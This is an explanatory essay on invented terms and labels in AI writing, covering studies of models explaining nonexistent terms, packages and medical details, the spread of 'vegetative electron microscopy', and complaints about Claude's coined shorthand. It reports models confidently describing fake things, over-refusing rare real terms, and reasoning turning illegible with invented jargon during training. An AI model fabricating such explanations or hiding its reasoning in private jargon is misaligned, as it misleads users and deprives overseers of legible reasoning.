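| "Type 2" | There is also a Type 1, and a rule for telling them apart |
| "the 40% threshold" | Someone studied many reports and found that readers behave differently above 40% |
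| "about a third of its readers" | Someone counted the readers before and after |

Without the labels and numbers, the passage means only "Your reports contain a lot of old material, and some people probably stop reading." The manager already knew the first part. The second is a reasonable guess, which the manager could check by asking a few recipients which sections they read last week. The original wording discourages this because it sounds as though someone has already checked.

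The threshold has no unit. If a report has one old appendix of ten pages and nine new sections of one page each, old material makes up 10% of its sections but 53% of its pages, so the report is either far below the threshold or well above it. Anyone who had measured a threshold would have had to choose between counting sections and counting pages.

False authority and invented precision need different corrections. If the assistant wrote "What I call the Skim Zone starts at 40%", it would be admitting that it coined the name, but the number would still be made up. A made-up figure presented as fact is a hallucination, and the assistant should remove it or replace it with something it has counted. If it has the team's files, it could write "11 of the 18 sections haven't changed since March", which is just as precise and which the manager can verify.

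There is less evidence on invented precision than on names. Giffin and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Ahn and colleagues told people about three symptoms. Some participants read about a disorder called "BLV" with "official diagnostic criteria". Others read that a few hundred people just happen to have all three symptoms. The first group was more likely to believe that the symptoms had a single cause. But those participants saw both a name and official criteria, so we can't tell from this study which one mattered.

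In a 2012 experiment on what he called the "nonsense math effect", Kimmo Eriksson added a meaningless equation to summaries of research. The equation raised ratings of the research's quality, mainly among people trained outside mathematics, science and technology. The experiment didn't test whether capital letters, numbered types or made-up percentages have a similar effect in ordinary advice.

### When a label impresses and when it repels

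Technical wording also discourages readers. In a 2020 study by Hillary Shulman and colleagues, people read about new technologies such as self-driving cars, with or without jargon. Those who got jargon found the text harder to read and were less engaged with the subject, even when definitions were available.

This is compatible with the experiments on satisfaction, because the two groups of researchers mostly asked different questions about different texts. Cruz and Lombrozo asked about both satisfaction and comprehensibility, and found that jargon made explanations less comprehensible in five of six comparisons. In one of those five, where jargon replaced plain words in circular explanations, it also made them more satisfying. So people can like an explanation more while finding it harder to understand. A label therefore seems most likely to impress when the explanation around it is weak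 and the reader knows little about the subject, and more likely to put readers off when it replaces plain words that were already clear.

Labels like "supervision paradox" may have less of this disadvantage because their parts are easy to read. That could make them more misleading than labels like "egenacidosis", but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds directly.

Jargon can usefully remind people that they need an expert. In several of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, people who read jargon were more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. They could ask a chemist about "acidogenesis", but no expert would know an invented term like "the supervision paradox".

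None of these experiments used answers from an AI assistant, so applying their results to assistants is an inference. People may trust an assistant more or less than an anonymous text. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that language models could learn to include jargon because people respond well to it, but they did not test any models. They also expect sceptical readers to react differently, and some people who read a lot of AI writing have become very sceptical of labels.

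### Accusing a text of coining a term

Tropes.fyi, a catalogue of AI writing habits, is an example of that scepticism. Its entry on invented concept labels tags them as "pseudo-analytical" and "false-rigor", and says they "name a thing, skip the argument". It treats several such labels in one piece as a strong sign of careless AI text. *All Tropes* lists 49 habits and marks invented concept labels as rising. A related entry, "appeal to familiarity", covers phrases such as "a classic", which present a claim as well known without evidence. The catalogue records what its makers have noticed and gives no counts, so it can't show how common these labels are.

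The complaint about skipping the argument fits the experiments on circular explanations well, but the entry's examples need checking. One of them, "the acceleration trap", is the title of a 2010 *Harvard Business Review* article in which Heike Bruch and Jochen Menges used the phrase for companies that keep taking on more than their employees can handle. A writer who uses it in that sense has borrowed a term, possibly from the article.

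Invented labels are easy to confuse with established terms when judged by form alone, because the pattern that tropes.fyi describes also fits "liquidity trap", "digital divide", "scope creep" and "productivity paradox", which are all established. Many coined labels sound convincing because they copy terms like these.

Before calling a term invented, a reader should search for the exact phrase together with the subject, and then check that the meaning matches. An assistant could write "acceleration trap" about software that slows down when developers add more servers, although earlier writers used the phrase for something else. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the assistant invented the term, since it may belong to a small group that has published little, so it is fairer to say "I can't find any earlier use of this" than "the AI made this up".

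Readers can often make a useful complaint about a term without knowing who coined it. If a text mentions "the acceleration trap" and never explains it, most readers won't understand it, whoever coined it. Tropes.fyi itself uses many labels that look coined, such as "fractal summaries" and "synonym cycling", but it gives each one a description and an example, so readers can see what it means and decide whether the habit is real.

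## What models do with terms that do not exist

A manager who searches for "reporting ratchet" and finds nothing may well ask a second assistant what it means. Researchers have tested many versions of this situation. They make up a plausible term, check that nobody seems to have used it, and see whether a model abstains or explains the term as if it were real. The answers are easier to grade than answers to most factual questions, because any confident explanation of a non-existent term is a hallucination.

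*HypoTermQA* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2024) is an early test of how models handle invented terms. GPT-3.5 invented 50 terms for each of 20 popular topics, and the test kept only those that got no results in an exact-phrase web search. It paired each one with real terms from Wikipedia, so a question could contain both the invented "turbo-jump dribble" and the real basketball move "alley-oop". An answer counted as valid only if it handled both terms correctly. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to 5.7% of the questions that contained an invented term, and Llama 2 70B to 5.6%. On a smaller sample, ChatGPT did best, with 11.7%. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

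### How PhantomBench makes up its terms

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a much larger test built from real vocabulary in medicine, science and law. A program cut some words in two and joined the pieces, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words of a real term, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Many of the resulting terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", contain only existing words, and these are the most similar to "reporting ratchet". The program also made up names of events, conferences and creative works by joining a common pattern to a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner".

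This gave 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, academic papers, books and code, and discarded any that appeared even once. That removed 28% of them, and more than a third of the rejected phrases had appeared over 100 times. An assistant that combines familiar words into a new compound could therefore easily produce one that people already use, perhaps with another meaning. After thinning out repetitive names, they had 62,411 concepts, of which 36,901 were terms and the rest were names.

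A term can exist without appearing in Dolma, whose data ends in 2023. Jung and Gonen used a model with web search to check 2,260 of the concepts, and it flagged 4.6% as existing. Excluding those barely changed the results.

Readers could guess the meaning of some of the made-up terms. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could make a sensible guess at "levamisole dermatitis" without having seen the phrase. PhantomBench counts such an answer as abstention if the model makes clear that it is guessing from the parts, and as a hallucination if the model presents the guess as the established meaning.

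The hallucination rate is the share of answers that do not abstain:

*HR* = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[answer *i* does not abstain]

Here *N* is the number of answers, and the bracket is 1 for an answer that treats the concept as real and 0 for one that abstains. If a model treats 334 of 1,000 made-up terms as real, its rate is 33.4%.

Jung and Gonen had so many answers to grade that they used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. To check the judge, they had four people label the same 120 answers. They then compared it with each person in turn, and each time it agreed with the other three people about as well as that person did.

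### Asking what a term means

Jung and Gonen ran the full test on six widely used open models, all fairly small. When they asked whether a concept existed, the models wrongly treated it as real 16.2% of the time. When they asked what a concept meant, the rate was 33.4%.

The rates behind these averages vary widely between models. Across all the questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 7.3% and Gemma 3 12B had 73.3%. Without Gemma 3, the averages fall to about 10% for existence and 23% for meaning, so the gap between the two questions doesn't depend on that one model.

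The question "What does 'reporting ratchet' mean?" presupposes that the term has a meaning, unlike "Is 'reporting ratchet' a real term?" The difference in hallucination rates between the two questions also appears in larger and newer models, where it is often wider. The table gives hallucination rates for a sample of 1,060 made-up terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it start? |
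|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash explained more of the made-up terms than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. It did better with made-up names, answering 14% of the questions about dates, compared with 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places are easier to decline because they call for a specific fact, while many different answers could seem plausible when the question is about meaning. Models also struggled when asked where a term's name came from or what people use it for. Users often ask assistants open-ended questions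 like these.

The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They rarely said that a made-up term existed when asked directly, but they did badly on the other questions. Giving GPT-OSS 20B more room to reason cut its rate on questions about meaning from 55% to 41%. That drop is hard to interpret because the rates cover only finished answers, and with more room to reason the model finished 80% of its answers about meaning and 25% of those about place.

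Specialist training didn't reliably help. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, hallucinated on 47% of made-up medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. But BioMistral and a model trained for law both did worse than the general models they came from.

Jung and Gonen tested the models without web search, which commercial chat apps now often use before answering. They noticed that search helps in many cases because the model gets no results for the term. It helps less with rare terms that return a few results, and hospitals and other organisations with strict privacy rules may not allow it.

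They also tested no Claude models, which seem to behave differently. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* describes BullshitBench, a test that asks models nonsense questions. Before the third quarter of 2025, every model accepted the nonsense at least half the time. Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time. Arena, a site that compares AI models, found that extended reasoning made most other developers' models worse at pushing back, and takes Claude's lead as a sign that developers can train models to do so. A nonsense question can contain more clues that something is wrong than a single made-up term can, so a model that does well on BullshitBench might still explain "reporting ratchet" as if it were a real term.

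### Models that abstain too much

Jung and Gonen also asked models about real concepts, because a model could get a perfect score on made-up terms by never explaining anything. Most models abstained much more often on the made-up concepts. But the models that did best on those, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel had found the same trade-off in 2023. The models that identified more invented terms also denied the existence of more real ones.

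Models have the most trouble telling made-up terms from rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention on made-up concepts correlated strongly (0.78, where 1 is a perfect match) with abstention on real concepts that appeared in Dolma at most 15 times. The correlation with abstention on common concepts was only 0.31.

Suppose a hypothetical model abstains on 90% of fake terms and 30% of rare real ones, and users ask it about 100 unfamiliar terms, of which 5 are fake. It would abstain on 4 or 5 of the fake terms and 28 or 29 of the real ones, so most of the terms it abstains on would be real. The model could truthfully answer "I don't know this term" each time, but it would usually be wrong if it answered "there is no such term".

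A model can also introduce new errors when it abstains. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information about related things in 17% of them. When asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", one model correctly said that no such event seemed to be on record, but then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta. If an assistant tells the manager that "reporting ratchet" isn't an established term but resembles the "ratchet effect", the manager still has to check the resemblance.

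### Made-up software

Programmers often ask assistants about packages, which are bundles of published code that anyone can install by name. If a model treats a nonexistent package as real, an attacker can publish harmful code under that name and wait for someone to install it.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 trick requests, most of which named something that doesn't exist or asked for something impossible. An LLM judge, which agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample, classified 54% of the answers as hallucinations and 31% as refusals. The rest handled the request sensibly in another way, such as by correcting a misspelled name.

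All 17 models hallucinated when asked for the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", a non-existent method for indexing text. The model gpt-oss 120B described it in the style of a research paper and credited it to a mix of real and invented authors. MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated least overall, credited a made-up package for cleaning up web content to Microsoft. These false credits added authority to names that already sounded official. Dasu and colleagues point out that an invented vendor removes the reader's reason to check.

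In only 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the thing might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In another 66%, it was confident and gave no warning. These shares are rough because the judge's labels matched the human labels on only 67% of the finer distinctions.

Models were good at spotting names that looked wrong, catching 86% of misspelled package names, but they hallucinated 94% of the time for correctly spelled, fictional JavaScript packages. Similarly, in PhantomBench, models were somewhat more likely to explain made-up concepts that looked more plausible. This suggests a model would question "reportflation" sooner than "reporting ratchet".

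Larger models hallucinated less, but they improved much more on requests that were impossible in theory (from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest) than on requests involving plausible things that don't exist (from 88% to 61%). Wording may also matter. Requests for "internal docs" led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% when the user claimed to be learning the programming language, but each request appeared in only one wording.

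In 18% of the hallucinations about non-existent things, the model wrote ordinary code that used only real parts and attached the fictional name to it. Running that code would not reveal that the name was fictional. Advice can have the same problem. Cutting old sections from a report may be sensible even though the "reporting ratchet" is not a recognised effect, and a manager who finds that the advice works may take this as evidence that the effect is real.

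On 91 similar requests that they could fulfil, these models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 answers. They may have avoided the trade-off seen in PhantomBench because Dasu and colleagues did not set out to choose obscure real packages and methods, and models have the most trouble telling real terms from fake ones when the terms are obscure.

### Made-up details in medical cases

A question about a single term draws attention to that term. In a 2025 study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues instead hid made-up terms among ordinary details. They wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one fabricated detail, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* says could be a disease, symptom or test.

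According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), six models accepted or elaborated on a fabricated detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases. Adding one line to the prompt, warning that the information might be inaccurate, reduced the average rate from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less varied, did little to reduce the rate.

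A short warning can remove much of the problem, but the models that received it still accepted more than two in five of the fabrications. The warning could also make a model treat genuine details as doubtful.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study from February 2026, also involving Omar. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, says models can treat confident medical language as true by default, even when it is clearly wrong. For example, a model can repeat a made-up recommendation from a hospital discharge note as if it were standard care.

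Hallucination rates don't show how much harm an error would do. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) note in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that a clinician would use a fabricated citation differently from a fabricated protocol, although a simple rate counts them equally.

### How a meaningless phrase gets a record

Tests with made-up terms work only if nobody has used them before. Once a few people have published a meaningless phrase, anyone who looks it up will find it.

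"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two unrelated accidents. Software used to digitise two biology papers from the 1950s read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. This was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

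Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently filled in the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source is CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train models.

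The phrase became more common in papers in the 2020s, and by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 that contained it. The increase is consistent with authors using AI to write or translate, but it doesn't prove that any particular paper got the phrase from a model.

When Retraction Watch (2025) asked Elsevier about one of the papers, a spokesperson defended the phrase, saying the journal's editor was content with it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Much like the models in these tests, the editor had worked out a meaning from the parts of an unfamiliar phrase and accepted it. Elsevier later issued a correction.

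A few search results are therefore weak evidence that a term is established. PhantomBench's corpus check discards a phrase after a single match. This is sensible for building a test of fake terms, but the check would count "vegetative electron microscopy" as an existing term if the corpus contained just one paper that used it. The evidence is stronger if a source defines the term and other people use it in the same sense.

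Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, worked with her team to invent "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly related to computer screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it. In the preprints, they thanked colleagues at the "Starship Enterprise", and at least one preprint stated that the whole paper was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and some scientists later cited the preprints.

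Some chatbots brought up bixonimania when users had only asked about discoloured eyelids, so those users had no particular reason to doubt the term. The chatbots hadn't coined it, but users couldn't have told that from the answer.

### Do models that accept invented terms also invent them?

Most of these tests give a model a made-up term and measure how readily it treats the term as real. They don't measure how often an assistant coins terms of its own. An assistant could reject every fake term that users ask about and still coin one, such as "the reporting ratchet", in its next answer.

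Dasu and colleagues came closer to testing this. They included open coding tasks that named nothing fictional and checked whether the model would invent something itself. Even on similar requests that models could fulfil, 5% of the answers were hallucinations, including some that invented a named construction where a standard one would have worked. But code is a special case, and measuring how often an assistant coins terms in ordinary explanations would require auditing its answers.

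An assistant that coins a term could still come to treat it as established later in the same conversation. It normally bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Once it has written "That's the reporting ratchet", the phrase is part of that text, and nothing marks it as invented. If the manager then asks "What causes the reporting ratchet?", the question presupposes that the ratchet exists, and the assistant's earlier answer appears to confirm it. The assistant may then list causes, stages and perhaps a researcher who discovered it. The manager would have a name and a detailed account that seem to support each other, although the assistant made up both.

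No study seems to have tested this with coined terms. The closest evidence is about other kinds of error, and it is mixed. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in multi-turn conversations, found that only 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer came up again later. Models hallucinated more as the conversation went on in tasks that required citations, and the researchers argue that this was because the models built on their own earlier mistakes. On coding tasks, however, the hallucination rate fell.

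*MM-Snowball* (2026) studies how a false premise spreads through a conversation about an image. A tester asks about something that isn't in the picture, refers to it as "it" in the next question, and then asks the model to reason about it. A model that accepted the premise can then draw conclusions that follow from it but have nothing to do with the picture. The manager's follow-up question is very similar, except that the assistant, rather than a tester, would have introduced the ratchet.

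*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) found that when a conversation started from a hallucinated answer, models tended to sound unsure and change their position repeatedly. In one example, a model that had given the wrong title for a musical briefly mentioned the right one, then went back to its mistake. An assistant might waver about the reporting ratchet in the same way, which would at least give the manager a hint that something was wrong. But a term the assistant has just coined has no correct definition for it to remember, as the musical had a correct title, so the only accurate answer would be that the assistant made the term up.

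The manager can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation, preferably with an assistant that can search the web, and asking "Is 'reporting ratchet' an established term, and who defined it?"

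## Invented shorthand in coding assistants and its possible causes

A coding assistant can work on a project for hours, writing plans, notes, code comments and summaries for the people it works with. In the summer of 2026, many of those people complained that they couldn't follow what it wrote.

On 6 July, a Reddit user wrote that Claude "invents concepts without defining them and bakes them into specs and plans". According to mcp.directory, the post drew more than 700 upvotes and 376 comments in its first day. The user wanted Claude to write plainly, as OpenAI's coding assistant Codex seemed to do by default. On 20 August, the independent newsletter The Daily Claude (2026) reported that the prose of a newer model, Opus 5, was the top complaint on two Reddit forums about Claude. Anthropic released a "Concise" setting for Claude's output the same day.

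The shorthand caused practical problems for some users. The programmer whose "initialVerification" had become "IV" wrote rules to reject such terms automatically, because they were getting into the application's vocabulary. Colleagues who weren't in the original conversation also have to work from the plans Claude writes, as does Claude in later sessions.

The manager could run into the same problem without writing any code. Suppose an assistant spends an afternoon rebuilding the template for the weekly report and finishes with this message, made up for this example:

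> Carry set is gated on the LC pass. Parked 4 orphans, so the Friday path is clean.

The assistant's message means "I'll move the sections you want to keep once someone has checked the old material. Four sections have no owner, so I set them aside. Friday's report can go out as usual." The original is 15 words shorter, but the manager can't understand it without reading the assistant's notes. "Carry set" and "LC", for "legacy content", are labels the assistant made up while it worked. "Gated on" is an established phrase for having to wait for something else. A manager who looks up "orphan" may find only a typesetting term for a stray line at the bottom of a page.

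### Which words did people object to?

The real complaints cover a similar mixture. The table sorts some of the expressions that came up in the Reddit thread.

| Expression | Established meaning | What seems to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "IV" | None for "initialVerification" | Coined |
| "blast radius" | How much breaks if a change goes wrong | Overused |
| "footgun" | A feature that makes it easy to hurt yourself by accident | Overused, and unfamiliar to many readers |
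| "yak shaving" | A chain of small preliminary tasks that bury the original goal | Overused, and unfamiliar to many readers |
| "load-bearing" | Supporting something that depends on it | Overused, and misapplied to trivial code |
| "fan out" | To split a job among several workers at once | Misapplied to anything that runs in the background |
| "clique" | A small, exclusive circle, or a fully connected set of points | Misapplied to any group |

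Reddit's automatic summary of the thread listed ten recurring expressions, all existing words or phrases, along with Claude's habit of making up acronyms. Claude may have used some of the words, such as "spine" and "substrate", in a new sense, but nobody can check that from the list alone.

The list probably understates how often Claude coins terms, though, because it collects expressions that many users had seen. Hundreds of users can recognise "load-bearing" as the same habit, but each would complain about a different coined term. "IV" meant "initialVerification" only in one programmer's project, and a label like "carry set" might appear in one plan and nowhere else.

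Unfamiliar terms are also harder to understand when several appear in one sentence than when they are spread over a page. A reader can often guess one strange word from the words around it, but "Carry set is gated on the LC pass" has few familiar words to guess from.

### Readers who like the shorthand

Some commenters in the Reddit thread objected that "footgun" and "yak shaving" had been programmers' slang for decades before Claude. Another enjoyed "blast radius". A team that already knows these words would lose time if Claude explained them.

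A technical term can also be more exact than the plain word. For example, Claude often describes two files as "byte-identical". If the manager saves the same report from two programs, the text may match word for word while the files differ in ways a reader can't see. Most people would call those reports duplicates, but they are not byte-identical. A programmer checking whether a change affected a file may need to know the difference.

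In his University of Waterloo interview, Deng says Claude can draw on precise terms from many communities, more than any one person necessarily could. His Claudish translator, which comes with a dictionary, has had more than a million views on X. He also finds learning the style useful because someone who knows it doesn't have to keep asking the assistant for simpler explanations.

Deng's explanation works well for established terms that a reader doesn't know. It doesn't cover "IV", which no community uses for initial verification, so learning Claudish would not have helped a newcomer to that project.

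Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), a newsletter issue by a programmer who can no longer make sense of many descriptions of code changes, takes a middle position. Jargon is a good shortcut between people in the same field who understand it equally well, but it becomes a problem when machines generate it for a mixed audience. "Bumped dependencies" is good because every programmer knows it means someone updated the packages. The bad alternative is longer and begins "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices." An assistant that replaced all its slang with phrases like this would be even harder to read.

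### How far has the style spread?

The best available count comes from pull requests, which are proposals to change shared code and normally include a written description for reviewers. The programmer Louis Abraham sorted descriptions from the code-hosting site GitHub into eight groups by the words they contained. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026 (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

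Gruber takes this as a measure of how repetitive Claude's wording is. The timing and the vocabulary make that plausible, but Abraham didn't know who or what had written each description, and he has said that tracking Claude would require labelled examples. Other assistants, and people who read assistants' output all day, may write in a similar style.

The 45% also measures how many descriptions are written in a certain style, not how many contain a coined term. Someone could write "this gate is load-bearing" in every description without coining anything. A count of single words would probably miss "carry set", because both words are common.

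People seem to pick up words from assistants. Deng has caught himself describing things as "byte-identical" or "[something]-gated". There is stronger evidence for words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 737,083 hours of podcast conversation that they had screened for unscripted speech. They estimated how often people would have used these words without ChatGPT, and found that actual use rose abruptly above that estimate. In their experiment with 496 people, participants started using a chatbot's words after a brief conversation with it, and still did so after an unrelated task.

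Readers can look up "delve" and "meticulous" in a dictionary, so the spread of these words does little to hinder understanding, but specialised terms are riskier. One programmer reported in an online discussion that "seam" had become the standard word at their company for a boundary between systems, and that it now appears in written descriptions of people's responsibilities. Claude didn't invent the term, which Michael Feathers used in a 2004 book for a place where you can change what a program does without editing the code there. A new employee who looks it up may find Feathers's meaning and not understand how it relates to a person's responsibilities.

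### Why training is the main suspect

In *Claudialect*, Jadhav (2026) says that Claude Code's verbal habits tend to last until the next model release. In one example from July 2025, Claude Code asked a user whether it should delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav contrasts such phrases with the playful verbs that the program displays while it works, which a person wrote and a setting can change. The model's own phrases come from training, and Jadhav argues that only a new model can get rid of them.

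The timing supports this, although a release can also bring new standing instructions. Instructions affect an assistant's style, but they don't seem to be the source of the shorthand. A commenter in the Reddit thread pointed out that Claude Code's default instructions already included a rule against shorthand.

Watermarking is an unlikely cause. A watermark slightly alters a model's choice of words so that software can later recognise the text. Gruber notes that Google's paper on one such system, SynthID-Text, reports that the system makes different answers to the same prompt more alike. But Anthropic was still planning to introduce watermarking in late August 2026, and people had been complaining about the shorthand since at least early July.

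People have proposed several specific causes for the style. Training as a whole is too broad an explanation, since it includes everything from learning from web text to practising on puzzles.

### Private notes that leak into the answer

On a long task, a reasoning model's written working can run to many pages. Labels are useful there for the same reason they are in anyone's notes. They would become a problem if the model kept using them when it reported back to the user.

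Direct evidence that a model makes up such labels comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model (Anthropic, 2026). A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's researchers sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Older Claude models summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers read the summaries and some of the original transcripts.

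In a few of the training tasks, the model's reasoning became illegible over long runs as it started to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The most extreme case was a card puzzle near the end of training, where the reasoning began in ordinary language but gradually became incomprehensible in most of the long attempts.

A likely reason for the shorthand is that reinforcement learning on a card puzzle rewards the right answer. If a private label helps the model keep track of the cards and no person has to read it, using it doesn't lower the score. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

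But the researchers also found that the model typically went back to more normal prose shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. Users may still have seen some of the jargon, and Anthropic doesn't say how often, if ever, the model didn't switch back. The review focused on worrying behaviour, so it could easily have missed a mildly confusing summary.

The problem also appeared in a separate test outside training. Two investigator models, one of them Mythos 5 itself, tested Mythos 5 in about 2,900 sessions based on some 1,450 scenarios, and a judge model scored the results. Illegible reasoning was clearly more common than in three earlier Claude models, but this category is broader than coined terms. Anthropic's example is a Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English phrase.

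Shorthand may reach readers most easily in plans and specifications. Unlike a chat reply, which is meant for a person, a plan is meant both for the person who approves it and for the assistant that will carry it out, so an assistant could reasonably write it in the style of its notes. That would fit the original Reddit complaint, which was about specs and plans.

Another commenter in the thread, who named Sonnet 5 and Fable as the worst offenders, said that reading Claude was like listening to it talk to itself. When the commenter pointed this out, Claude gave the same explanation. That doesn't confirm much, because a model can give a plausible account of its own behaviour without knowing the cause. In Anthropic's welfare interviews, Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the researchers to check its statements against evidence of its internal states.

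Models other than Claude also use odd private language. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model was full of ordinary words used in strange ways, such as "watchers" and "vantage". This finding also concerns the model's reasoning and doesn't show how much of this language users see.

Leaked notes can't easily explain every case. Some users say that Claude's phrasing gets denser the longer it works alone, which fits this explanation well. But they also see dense phrasing in its first reply to a simple question, when it has had little time to build up a private vocabulary.

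### Ratings that reward impressive writing

A model could also learn the style from human raters, who prefer fluent, confident answers. This would affect a first reply as much as the last message of a long task.

Mcp.directory supports this explanation with research on length bias, the tendency of raters and the models that imitate them to prefer longer answers, but that research doesn't fit the complaints very well. Length bias should produce padding like "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh", whereas "LC pass" is too short. A model could have both faults, writing too many sentences, each too terse for an outsider to understand, but length bias would explain only the number of sentences.

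Research on word choice is more closely related to invented shorthand. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, a 2025 conference paper by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts, probably because of language models. It found no evidence that the models' design or training text caused the overuse, but its comparison of models was "consistent with RLHF playing a role" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The results of a small online study were less clear, because participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

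Later the same year, Juzek and Ward tested the idea more directly. They imitated the rating procedure by asking people to choose between versions of a text, some of which contained words that Meta's Llama model overuses. For some of these words, people systematically preferred the versions that contained them. This is good evidence that ratings can teach a model to overuse a word.

Raters' liking for words such as "delve" and "intricate" is weaker evidence about coined terms, because readers understand those words and a rater could like them without being misled. A rater who sees "carry set" might be impressed or confused. The experiments on jargon in circular explanations suggest that some people would be impressed, since meaningless words like "egenacidosis" made those explanations more satisfying. But the people in those experiments weren't rating an assistant, and no model was trained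 on their answers.

Ratings could favour a style that many users dislike because raters may see one answer at a time and have no work that depends on it. A phrase like "blast radius" can seem apt in a single answer but become grating after a week to a programmer who reads Claude's writing all day and has to act on it.

Much of a coding model's training also involves no raters, because tests can score the programs it writes. If the shorthand mostly developed during that part of training, changing what raters reward might not remove it.

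### Agents that read each other's text

Developers increasingly have several agents work on a project together. Each agent reads what the others have written, so a label one of them makes up can become the group's normal word. This could happen without any human having seen a definition.

The main evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, whose groups of agents agreed on a name in 225 sessions. Of those names, 32% were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the words people had coined for the same things and 12% of the words single models coined.

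One explanation the researchers offer is that speakers shorten phrases they use often, as the pairs of students did when describing the tangram figures. An outsider who receives a message from a group of agents needs a longer description, as the students' new partners did.

However, the groups and the single models had different tasks. A single model received the parts of the word and only had to combine them. A group received a description of the situation, a set of characters and a sentence that listed ways of forming words in Korean. The difference between 32% and 12% could come from the instructions, the missing word parts or the conversation between agents. Isolating the effect of the conversation would require giving a single agent the same task as the groups.

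The instructions affected how often the agents coined names. In tests on three models, groups that just talked coined a name in 8–24% of sessions. Adding the characters and the social setting raised this to 38–84%, and adding the sentence about forming words raised it to 88–94%. The agents were still not told to coin anything, but the sentence was a strong hint. It also affected the kind of word they chose. When it mentioned only shortening, 44% of the names were abbreviations.

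The study shows that groups of agents can settle on shared abbreviations, and that many current models do this, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It doesn't show that agents left to work on a coding project will drift away from ordinary language. It covered only 25 situations, all in Korean, with the agents playing members of online communities.

Agents can also influence each other through files. If Claude writes "carry set" in a plan on Monday, it may read the plan on Tuesday and treat the term as part of the project. Mcp.directory warns that Claude can take such a file as the truth about the project. Some users say that a new Claude session understands notes they can't follow. If so, the shorthand works for the agents, and they have no practical reason to abandon it.

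The same thing could happen more slowly between generations of models. Developers train new models partly on text from the web, which now contains a lot of writing by older models. If almost half of recent pull request descriptions share one style, a future model could learn that style as the normal way to describe a code change. This is plausible, but Abraham's figures can't show whether it has begun.

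### Metaphors that save words

Many of the expressions that annoy people are metaphors. "Load-bearing" compares code to a wall, and "blast radius" compares a mistake to a bomb. Some users have noticed that Claude also describes files, tests and disks as if they were people who argue, lie or give evidence. They suggest it does this because a metaphor can express a complicated relation in few words.

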